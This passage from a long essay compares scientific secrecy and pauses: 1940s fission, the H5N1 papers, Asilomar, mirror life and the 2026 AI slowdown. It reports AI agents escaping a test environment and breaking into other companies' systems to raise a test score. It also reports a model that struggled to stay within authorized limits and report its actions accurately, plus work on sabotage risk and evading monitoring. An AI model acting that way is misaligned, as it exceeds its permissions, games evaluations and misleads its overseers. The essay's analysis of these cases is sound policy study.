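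That spring Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them, and they found that carbon absorbs very few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but kept it secret after a senior colleague, George Pegram, asked too. German physicists later measured carbon themselves, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. The secret lasted partly because of this error, which nobody in New York could have counted on. Weart writes only that publishing the figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

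In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published the first step toward making plutonium. They had not noticed that it had anything to do with fission, so they saw no reason to withhold it. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was already setting up a committee to review papers on fission before journals printed them. The committee passed harmless papers, showed sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers, and expected to publish those eventually with their original dates. Within weeks it controlled all American publication on fission, without any government involvement. Breit needed the agreement of only a few journal editors, whereas Szilard's scheme had needed the consent of every laboratory. The editors agreed while German troops were defeating France. Szilard's failed attempt still helped, since Breit had learned about the problem in long conversations with him and the physicist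 Eugene Wigner. Hatz reports Katja Grace's similar conclusion that Szilard's efforts probably contributed to the later censorship.

The lack of publications alerted Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped to discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei occasionally split on their own. While serving in the air force in early 1942, he went to a library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded to the discovery. He found no response and no other new papers on fission, and he noticed that the leading nuclear physicists had stopped publishing. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. Soviet spies had already obtained British plans, so the letter was probably not decisive. But Flerov was right, and he could work it out only because physicists had published so freely before, since missing papers would reveal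 little in a field that had always kept such work secret.

The discoverers of plutonium submitted two papers to the *Physical Review* in early 1941, and the journal printed them in April 1946. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) quotes the letters in which the editor, John Tate, asked colleagues whether to publish them. Edward Condon, president of the American Physical Society, thought more delay would only hold back research. Richard Tolman, who had chaired the Manhattan Project's committee on declassification, replied that Tate had no legal duty to consult anyone, though a prudent editor would. Two of the discoverers, Glenn Seaborg and Edwin McMillan, won a Nobel Prize in 1951, so the delay did not deprive them of credit.

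Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania who set out in the fall of 1945 to learn how the atomic bomb worked and publish the details. The bombing of Hiroshima had already revealed the most important secret, that a bomb would work, and former Manhattan Project scientists were already arguing that there was "no secret to be kept".

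### The bird flu papers

Biologists faced the same decision in peacetime in 2011. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in influenza research. The natural virus rarely passed from person to person, but it had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

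The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advises the US government on dual-use research, whose results can readily be used for both good and harm. In December 2011 it asked the journals to print the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. People with a good reason to see the full papers, such as health officials watching for dangerous mutations, would receive them.

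Nobody could find a way to do this, because someone would have had to decide who qualified in dozens of countries and then rely on all those people to keep the information secret. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization, attended mainly by influenza experts, concluded that no workable system could be ready soon and that full publication after a delay would be better. Fouchier had also described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011.

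In March the board read revised versions and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Fouchier had made it clearer that his virus did not kill the ferrets that caught it through the air. The board also gave more weight to how the details might help people monitoring the virus in birds. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government granted him an export license.

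Breit's committee could send sensitive papers to a small group of physicists who knew one another and were on the same side. But influenza monitoring depends on laboratories wherever birds catch the virus, including in countries that American officials would have hesitated to trust. The board could not have informed everyone defending against the virus without a serious risk of informing an attacker too.

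### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing a dangerous result does more to help people who want to misuse it or people trying to prevent misuse. Attackers benefit most if they are skilled enough to apply the result but not to discover it themselves. Defenders benefit if they did not already know about the danger, an effective defense exists, and people can adopt it cheaply.

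Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. The software's maker can usually fix the flaw within weeks and send the fix to users automatically, and hackers might well have found the flaw anyway. A paper on a new virus, however, may help an attacker long before anyone has a vaccine, and there is still none for HIV after decades of work. In 1939 nobody had any defense against an atomic bomb, so publication could at most prompt a threatened country to build its own.

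When AI researchers began to argue about withholding results, they took most of their ideas from computer security. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. It held back the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and product reviews. It then released them in stages until November. Before the last release, two master's students at Brown University recreated the model to show that a malicious person could easily do so. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing. Researchers at the University of Washington built a model called Grover to write disinformation, and published the code because they thought defenders needed to study the attack.

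GPT-2 looks harmless now, but OpenAI's critics also assumed that disclosing a danger helps people fix it, which is more often true of software. A company can fix a software flaw with an update, but it can't use one to stop readers from believing a fake article. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that openness probably brings smaller security benefits in AI than in computer security. They leave out its other benefits, such as economic growth and faster science, which could still justify publishing.

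Whether withholding a 2026 model helps depends largely on what people use it for. If a model finds software flaws, defenders can gain a great deal by having it a few weeks before attackers do. Such a short head start helps less when a model can help design pathogens, as with the bird flu papers, because a vaccine takes much longer to produce than a software fix.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same result. They want researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is the right question for a journal drawing up rules, but Joliot had to guess what other physicists would actually do. Szilard thought silence could influence them. He argued that if the Columbia group kept reading Joliot's results while withholding its own, Joliot would be at a disadvantage and would have to withhold his too. Pegram gave up on withholding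 before this could be tested.

### What AI companies withhold in 2026

Frontier companies now routinely keep their methods secret and use some of their strongest models only internally. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. *Anthropic Risk Report*, in the newsletter thezvi, suggests possible reasons for keeping one of them internal: it might be specialized for internal work, it might be too dangerous, or its release might speed up other developers.

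A company can also give different people different access. In November 2026 Anthropic announced two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2. This is close to what the biosecurity board wanted in 2011, but it is more practical because customers use the model without receiving a copy. The company can therefore end a customer's access later, whereas a biologist who has read a method still knows it. The arrangement still depends on the company choosing applicants carefully and protecting the model from theft. It would also lose most of its value if a rival released the weights of an equally capable model.

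Anthropic has also withheld evidence about its own research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing staff. In its report of November 5, 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In return for access, METR let Anthropic remove anything from the public version. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's statement that the full report ran to about 100 pages and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only what access it had, that Anthropic had removed material, and whether METR's findings depended on that material.

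Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained the decision in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

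This case resembles the carbon measurement more than the bird flu papers, because Anthropic feared that others would make faster progress. American secrecy in 1940 slowed German physicists while the United States went on to build the bomb. Anthropic can likewise keep using whatever it withholds, so its secrecy slows other developers but not Anthropic. Every rival also learned from the report that such a speed-up was possible, which may encourage them to look for the method.

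### Safety and profit

McCandlish's two reasons are hard to separate because both favor hiding the same things. A method that speeds up research is commercially valuable, and if faster progress is dangerous, it is also dangerous to publish. Szilard faced similar doubts about his motives in the 1930s, when he patented his ideas about chain reactions to control their use. Weart reports that British physicists suspected him of wanting money. But Szilard persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, which someone hoping to sell licenses is unlikely to have done.

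To judge why a company withholds a result, an outsider can start by asking how much money the company loses by doing so. A company that doesn't release a strong model gives up sales, although it may recover the loss by using the model to build the next one. Keeping a method from competitors usually costs the company nothing, so an outsider can learn very little about its motives from that secrecy.

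Safety can justify a company in hiding how to do something dangerous, but it seldom justifies hiding how great the danger is. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR read public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic had issued in August, along with other internal data, and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The understatement may have been an honest misjudgment, but Anthropic did not need it to protect its methods.

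METR applied a more systematic check earlier in the year. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judged the redactions in Anthropic's report on whether a Claude model might sabotage the company's work or help to cause a catastrophe. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the company had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any of the missing material bore on METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic had attributed four redactions to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR broadly accepted these labels, although one of the four passages was only commercially sensitive. The hidden text had little influence on METR's conclusions, so readers lost little, and much less than they did in November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the public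 has to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal.

Such checks matter because companies make mistakes when they assess themselves. In May, METR (2026) found that part of another Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

In The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*, the political scientist John Mark Hansen makes the broader objection that private ownership of scientific ideas, like the military secrecy that atomic scientists in Chicago fought in the 1940s, keeps the public out of decisions that belong to it. Szilard, one of those scientists, had earlier campaigned to keep fission results secret. The two positions were consistent, because voters needed to know what a bomb could do but not how many neutrons carbon absorbs. This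 line is harder to draw in AI, because the public needs to know why research has sped up to judge how fast the technology will advance, and a full explanation would also teach rivals how to speed up their own research.

Breit's committee offers a partial answer. Physicists other than the author read each paper and decided what to withhold, and the plan was to publish everything later. Anthropic chose its own redactions and gave no date for lifting them. If an evaluator or a public agency chose the redactions and had to review them after a fixed time, outsiders would have less need to guess the company's motives, because someone with no financial interest in the secret would have decided that the safety reason was good enough.

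## Pauses agreed among researchers

The physicists who withheld their fission results in 1940 continued their experiments. In a moratorium, researchers pause certain experiments, so they have no dangerous results to keep secret. But everyone able to do the work has to stop, and somebody has to decide when it may resume. Biologists managed this with recombinant DNA in 1974, and people who want AI research to slow down often cite their example.

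### How the recombinant DNA moratorium worked

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, joined DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 to DNA from a virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*. He planned to put the combined DNA into bacteria, but colleagues objected because SV40 causes tumors in hamsters and *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so he put off that step. In January 1973 he organized a first meeting on laboratory hazards at Asilomar. The same year Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer published a simpler way of copying foreign DNA in bacteria, and it became clear that many other laboratories could soon do such work. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) recounts how scientists at a conference in June 1973 wrote to the National Academy of Sciences about the danger, and the Academy asked Berg to lead a study group.

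Berg and ten colleagues published their letter in July 1974, asking biologists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumors, into bacteria that could copy it. They asked only for caution in joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA. They admitted that the hazards were only potential, and wanted the deferral to last until scientists had assessed them or found ways to prevent the new molecules from spreading. They also called for an international meeting early the next year, at which the pause could be reconsidered.

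About 140 scientists, mostly molecular biologists, met at Asilomar for four days in February 1975, along with a few lawyers and journalists. Some, including Joshua Lederberg, opposed formal restrictions. The participants agreed to let most of the work resume if researchers matched their precautions to the estimated risk. Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchanged genes in nature needed little more than ordinary good practice. Work with animal viruses needed better-equipped laboratories and biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Biologists still had to develop those bacteria. The participants thought a few experiments, such as copying genes from highly dangerous organisms, should not go ahead with the methods of the time.

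Participants met to decide how to do certain experiments without infecting anyone. The organizers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda, as David Baltimore told the opening session. Participants also did not discuss whether the public wanted this technology or who should own it.

### Why it held

No biologist is known to have openly defied the moratorium. Several conditions made it easier to keep:

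- Few laboratories could do the experiments. Many depended on Cohen for a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria, and he asked recipients to promise not to use it for the most worrying work.
- The letter covered a narrow class of experiments, and biologists could tell beforehand whether a plan fell within it.
- The National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for much of the American research, so defying colleagues meant risking a grant. The NIH turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976.
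- Little money was at stake. Stanford applied for a patent on the Cohen-Boyer method in November 1974, but Boyer did not co-found Genentech, the first major company based on it, until 1976.
- Biologists had safer work to do in the meantime, and expected to return to most of the deferred experiments once they had suitable precautions.

All five were present at once, so the case cannot show which mattered most. It does show that a voluntary pause can succeed without complete participation. At about the time of Berg's letter, the Soviet government was setting up a secret program to apply the new genetics to biological weapons. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, but the meeting did not stop the program. The moratorium still reduced the risk of an accident in open laboratories, as Berg's group had asked, because that risk did not depend on what a secret weapons laboratory did.

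### Who defined the problem

Blue and Hogan collect the main criticisms of Asilomar as a model for governing technology. By treating the dispute as one about laboratory safety, scientists made themselves the only people qualified to settle it. Everyone else could learn what the experts had decided, but had no part in deciding what the research was for. The historian Ben Hurlbut says this misunderstands democracy, because people should shape technologies according to a shared idea of the public good instead of leaving them to those who stand to profit.

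The participants also had an interest in reaching an agreement. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* reports that many feared Congress would legislate heavily if they failed, and that one said the guidelines were probably the fastest way back to normal science. This mixed motive does not make the precautions bad, but it gives outsiders a reason to ask whether the participants would have recommended a long halt if the evidence had called for one.

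According to Blue and Hogan, Berg argued that the meeting succeeded because it concentrated on plausible risks that technical experts could do something about. This convincingly explains why 140 people reached agreement in four days. They would hardly have done so if they had also tried to settle the ethics of altering human beings. But it does not answer the critics' main complaint, because a narrow meeting of experts would have been less objectionable if the public could have considered the wider questions elsewhere. Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had to create their own forum for that the following year.

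Many of the original organizers met again in 2000, this time with philosophers, historians and officials. They concluded that the model no longer suited biology. Opinions had polarized, the dispute over genetically modified food had shown that assurances about containment did not satisfy people with other concerns, and researchers now had commercial interests that made self-government hard to trust. In terms of the five conditions, far more money was at stake, and biologists had noticed this well before anyone tried to apply the model to AI.

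### Two early attempts in AI

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, invited AI researchers, entrepreneurs and other experts to the same conference center. They produced the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 voluntary statements that thousands of people later signed. One is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Others concern privacy, shared benefits and relations between researchers and policy-makers. Blue and Hogan find many of the principles vague. For example, the signers wanted healthy exchanges with policy-makers but did not explain what would make them healthy.

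A more basic difference from Berg's letter is that the signers of the principles did not agree to defer anything. A biologist in August 1974 could check whether a planned experiment was on the letter's list, but nobody could establish whether the signers of the principles had complied, because an AI researcher in 2017 could sign all 23 and continue the same work.

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute made a more definite request. In an open letter, it asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to develop shared safety rules. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose one if the companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no leading company announced a pause. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in April that the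 company was not training GPT-5 at the time, but he did not present this as compliance with the letter. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched a competing AI company, xAI, the same year.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asks what researchers would have done with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compares studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Berg's group, by contrast, had work for biologists to do during the moratorium, such as planning weaker bacteria and classifying experiments. Amodei's argument for waiting is better than John McCarthy's in 1972, because Amodei can say what has changed since 2023.

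But the signers of the 2023 letter also wanted time for rules and outside auditing, and companies could have begun developing both with weaker models. That might have given them more to build on when Amodei changed his mind three years later.

### The slowdown of 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a locked test environment. They had broken into the systems of at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. Within days, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories, including senior executives, had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic,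 DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow down.

Amodei published his essay on September 12, four days after a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic had brought the subject worldwide attention. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was speeding up the development of its own successors, and a more capable group of agents that behaved like OpenAI's might do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

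1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe and to have outsiders confirm that they had done so, but he did not ask anyone to stop training models.

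Altman and Musk agreed the same day, and a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail lists the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft's AI business among the supporters of slowing down. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta preferred to let each laboratory set its own pace, because companies already face lawsuits if their models cause harm. The threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but a much weaker reason to prevent a disaster whose damage they could never pay for. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train AI, rejected a pause.

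Two companies are known to have delayed some work. One of them, OpenAI, stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. Late that month it also halted the release of a new model. Researchers commenting in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* discussed problems with keeping the model within what users had authorized and getting it to report its actions accurately. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies groups of AI agents, found it odd that anyone would debate the decision, since nobody would expect a carmaker to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

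His comparison also explains why this was not a moratorium. A carmaker that holds back a faulty car is meeting its own standard and doesn't need its competitors to act. OpenAI had applied that standard differently on September 3, when it released a model called Astra while acknowledging that it was becoming harder to understand what its models could do.

Anthropic later postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a November 30 announcement by Amodei quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). The company wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more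 capable, and it wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw the original schedule or can tell when training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic also continued to release products, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay. The delay was probably real, since Anthropic had also described it in the documents for its share sale, where a false statement can have legal consequences. But Anthropic was changing only its own schedule. By early December the companies had not agreed with each other to defer any particular kind of training, whereas the biologists had agreed to defer particular kinds of experiments.

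### The argument that rivals will continue

Companies say they are reluctant to stop because their rivals would carry on. Axios describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. If each of two companies does better by racing, whatever the other does, both will race, even though both would prefer that they both slow down.

Altman described different preferences when he told employees in September that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. In what game theorists call an assurance game, a company wants to slow down if the others do, and needs only to know that they are doing it. Evaluators who can see inside every company may be enough for that, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma a company would still gain by cheating, so somebody also has to punish companies that cheat.

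The executives' conduct fits both descriptions. OpenAI and Anthropic each accepted a short delay without a promise from the other, which a company that always gains by racing would not do. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, complain that they make major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, which amounts to a request for assurance. But the delays were brief, and companies may be much less willing to give up a year's lead than a six-week one.

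The argument that rivals would continue anyway has better factual support in AI than it had in 1939, because AI companies can see one another's products, whereas Frédéric Joliot greatly overestimated how many laboratories he was racing. Even so, the argument can only justify refusing to stop alone. A company that gives its rivals as the reason for continuing has every reason to accept a verifiable agreement that binds them too, and if it turns one down, the rivals were not its real reason. Rivals also hurry partly because of what the company itself releases, so slowing down may reduce the pressure on them.

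The same argument is harder to answer when the competitors are countries. Amodei thinks American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, because otherwise Chinese developers will overtake them. He estimates that this lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, so a six-week delay would use up about a tenth to a quarter of it. To gain more time, he wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and to prevent Chinese companies from copying American models.

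Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large the United States' lead over China would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. She argues that Americans keep finding new reasons to feel threatened even though evaluations consistently place Chinese models behind. She also argues that trying to increase the lead can mean speeding up American research, including the use of AI to improve AI. Her objection shows that the lead cannot serve as a condition for a pause unless someone says beforehand how many months are enough, much as Berg's group said beforehand what would end its pause, though it does not show that China would reciprocate.

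Competition law creates a difficulty that the biologists never had. If competing companies agree to delay better products, a court may treat the agreement as a cartel, whatever their motives. Two people with knowledge of the matter told the New York Times that AI companies feared this (The Irish Times reprinted the report). Amodei also says that some useful forms of coordination need government support. President Trump, however, has called the alarm about AI a hoax and said that slowing down only helps China.

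The companies also have shareholders to consider. In its share prospectus, Anthropic warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Its shares began trading on November 19, and TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* expects OpenAI's to follow in 2027. Caution does not always lower a company's share price. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent on the day the six-week delay made the news, although funds that track stock indexes had to buy them that day anyway. A delay long enough to lose customers would be a better test of how investors react.

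Frontier AI comes closest to meeting the first of the five conditions that helped the biologists, because few companies can afford the largest training runs. It partly meets the last, because researchers can study existing models while they wait, and Amodei calls those models a gold mine for safety research. It doesn't meet two others, because no single funder can discipline the companies and the money at stake is enormous. The remaining condition is that the pause cover only a narrow class of work, which OpenAI tried to define in November.

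### A limit measured by perplexity

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Researchers then test it on text that they kept out of the training data. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to the N tokens that actually came next, its loss is

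L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower scores are better. OpenAI's loss on its main test data fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8.

Pachocki favors the measure because unexpected abilities have appeared as it fell. Most tests of particular skills stop being informative once models get nearly everything right, while loss can be compared over many years. Altman and Brockman took up the proposal on November 30. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would let developers pass each limit only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. To pass the first, developers would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the models are doing. This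 resembles the Asilomar rule of matching containment to risk, with perplexity as the main guide to risk. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki named no first limit and no date.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company to OpenAI's "AI speed limit" initiative on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but thought it had three drawbacks as a limit, which the Chinese news site IT之家 reports in detail in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

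The first is that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well. This can greatly improve its abilities while its pretraining loss stays the same. Kaplan compared the losses of several OpenAI models with their scores on an index that combines many tests of ability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
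|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was the more capable model.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily game the measure once something depended on it, for example by choosing training data that resembled the test. The third is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. If the rewards are badly designed, this training can teach a model to chase a high score instead of doing what people want, which is how OpenAI's agents had behaved in July. A limit on loss could therefore make models more dangerous in one respect even if they stayed within the limit.

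These are strong objections to using loss alone, but OpenAI had not proposed that. Altman and Brockman wanted other evaluations as well. Mint's *Explained* lists weaknesses that Pachocki had admitted himself. Companies use different test data, for example, and the measure ignores gains made after pretraining. Kaplan conceded part of Pachocki's case, since models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it out where people can read it.

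Kaplan would combine tests of finished models with direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring. He would also track how much AI is speeding up research, place outside auditors in the companies, and have developers wait before using a new model to build the next one. This combination would be harder to game than a single number, but it would also be harder to turn into a rule that companies could apply consistently, because each part requires judgment. Biologists at Asilomar also relied on judgment, but they were not deciding which of several competing businesses had to stop first.

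### Mirror life

Biologists are now trying to prevent the creation of mirror life, a kind of organism that does not yet exist. Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or a right glove. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and natural DNA contains right-handed sugars. Mirror life would be built from the opposite forms. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

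In December 2024, 38 scientists, including the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, warned in *Science* that a mirror bacterium could be extremely dangerous. Immune systems recognize and destroy microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defense against it. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably could not infect it. The scientists thought making one was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try unless strong new evidence showed it to be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for such work. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working toward a mirror cell and gave up the project. They and others continued the discussion at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025.

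Most of the conditions of 1974 are present again. Few laboratories have the skills, the forbidden goal is narrow, and no company depends on selling mirror bacteria. Researchers can still make mirror-image drugs without making anything that reproduces. The 38 were a wider group than the one that met at Asilomar and included ecologists, immunologists and public policy specialists, though they were still mostly experts. They have asked for more than Berg's group did, because an organism that spread without natural enemies might be impossible to remove. They want to rule out the organism itself and do not expect biologists to find a safe way to make it soon.

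Scientists disagree mainly about where to stop on the way to a mirror cell. A mirror-image ribosome, which would assemble mirror proteins, would let chemists make long ones much more easily and might lead to useful medicines. It would also remove one of the largest obstacles to a mirror cell. Some scientists would therefore stop before the ribosome, while others think that stopping there would give up valuable research long before it became dangerous. This disagreement is easier to handle than the one between OpenAI and Anthropic because no industry has yet formed around the ribosome. But the scientists' restraint has not been seriously tested, since nobody could make a mirror bacterium today even if they tried.

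## Refusing, resigning and warning the public

Kate Adamala could stop working on a mirror cell without asking anyone, because she ran her own laboratory. Most frontier AI researchers, like most physicists on the Manhattan Project, work on what their employer has decided to build. An employee who objects can refuse a task, leave, or warn other people. Refusing deprives one project of the employee's help, while leaving deprives the employer of all their work but also ends their access and influence. A warning slows the work only if someone who hears it has the power to act and uses it.

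### Refusing a task

Norbert Wiener had not expected his refusal in 1947 to stop anything, but Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, hoped that more could be achieved if many scientists refused. In a letter to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, Bethe (1995) called on scientists in all countries to stop working on nuclear weapons. He wrote that governments might never agree to end the development of these weapons, but that scientists could influence the process "by withholding their skills". A weapons laboratory can easily lose one physicist, though not all of them, so each has to believe that the others will refuse too, and an open letter gives them little reason to believe that.

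Google employees managed to coordinate a refusal inside one company. Google had joined Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used machine learning to find objects in drone video. In 2018 thousands of employees signed a letter asking Google to withdraw, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse in 2019 and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The employees had changed Google's conduct, but the Pentagon continued the program, and Lovely notes in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that Palantir took over the work. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* cites an estimate that Maven has let 20 people do targeting work that once needed 2,000.

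The change at Google did not last either. In 2024 the company fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government, and in early 2025 it dropped a policy against applications likely to cause harm. In 2026 more than 600 employees asked its chief executive to refuse classified military work, but Google signed a Pentagon deal anyway. Even a written condition had failed to bind it. When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they obtained clauses that barred military use of its technology and promised an independent ethics board, but Lovely reports that the board met once.

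In the spring of 2026, staff at Google DeepMind in Britain voted to unionize. One of their demands was a right for each employee to refuse projects on moral grounds. If Google did not agree, they were considering "research strikes", in which they would stop making major improvements to products but continue with minor updates to avoid detection. Such a strike might slow a product down, but managers would have no reason to negotiate if they did not know it was happening.

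Earlier proposals for supporting individual refusal relied on an oath. Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project, wanted scientists to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath. According to an article in Physics World, the reasoning is that doctors take an oath because they hold a patient's life in their hands, and scientists now have a similar power over humanity. The article suggests that students take a pledge when they graduate. Rotblat claimed only that an oath would have symbolic value and might make young scientists think about the wider issues.

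That modest claim is about right. Doctors also need a license, which a medical board can take away, whereas nobody needs one to train an AI model. A general promise to benefit humanity also doesn't settle difficult cases. Leo Szilard and Frédéric Joliot could both have sworn it in 1939 and still disagreed about publishing. Biosafety Now's *Nuclear Parallels* quotes a passage of Rotblat's Nobel lecture in which he wanted whistle-blowing to become part of scientists' ethos and accepted that they might face very severe consequences for it. Unlike an oath, a right to refuse reduces those consequences if the employer honors it.

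### Leaving in silence

Rotblat went to Los Alamos in early 1944 because he feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat says that in March General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said over dinner that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its own project, and he asked to leave. An article in The New York Review of Books reports that Rotblat told its author he made this decision because of the news about Germany, not Groves's remark.

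Security officers produced a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He easily refuted it, but they still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. He agreed to say he was worried about his wife in Poland, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

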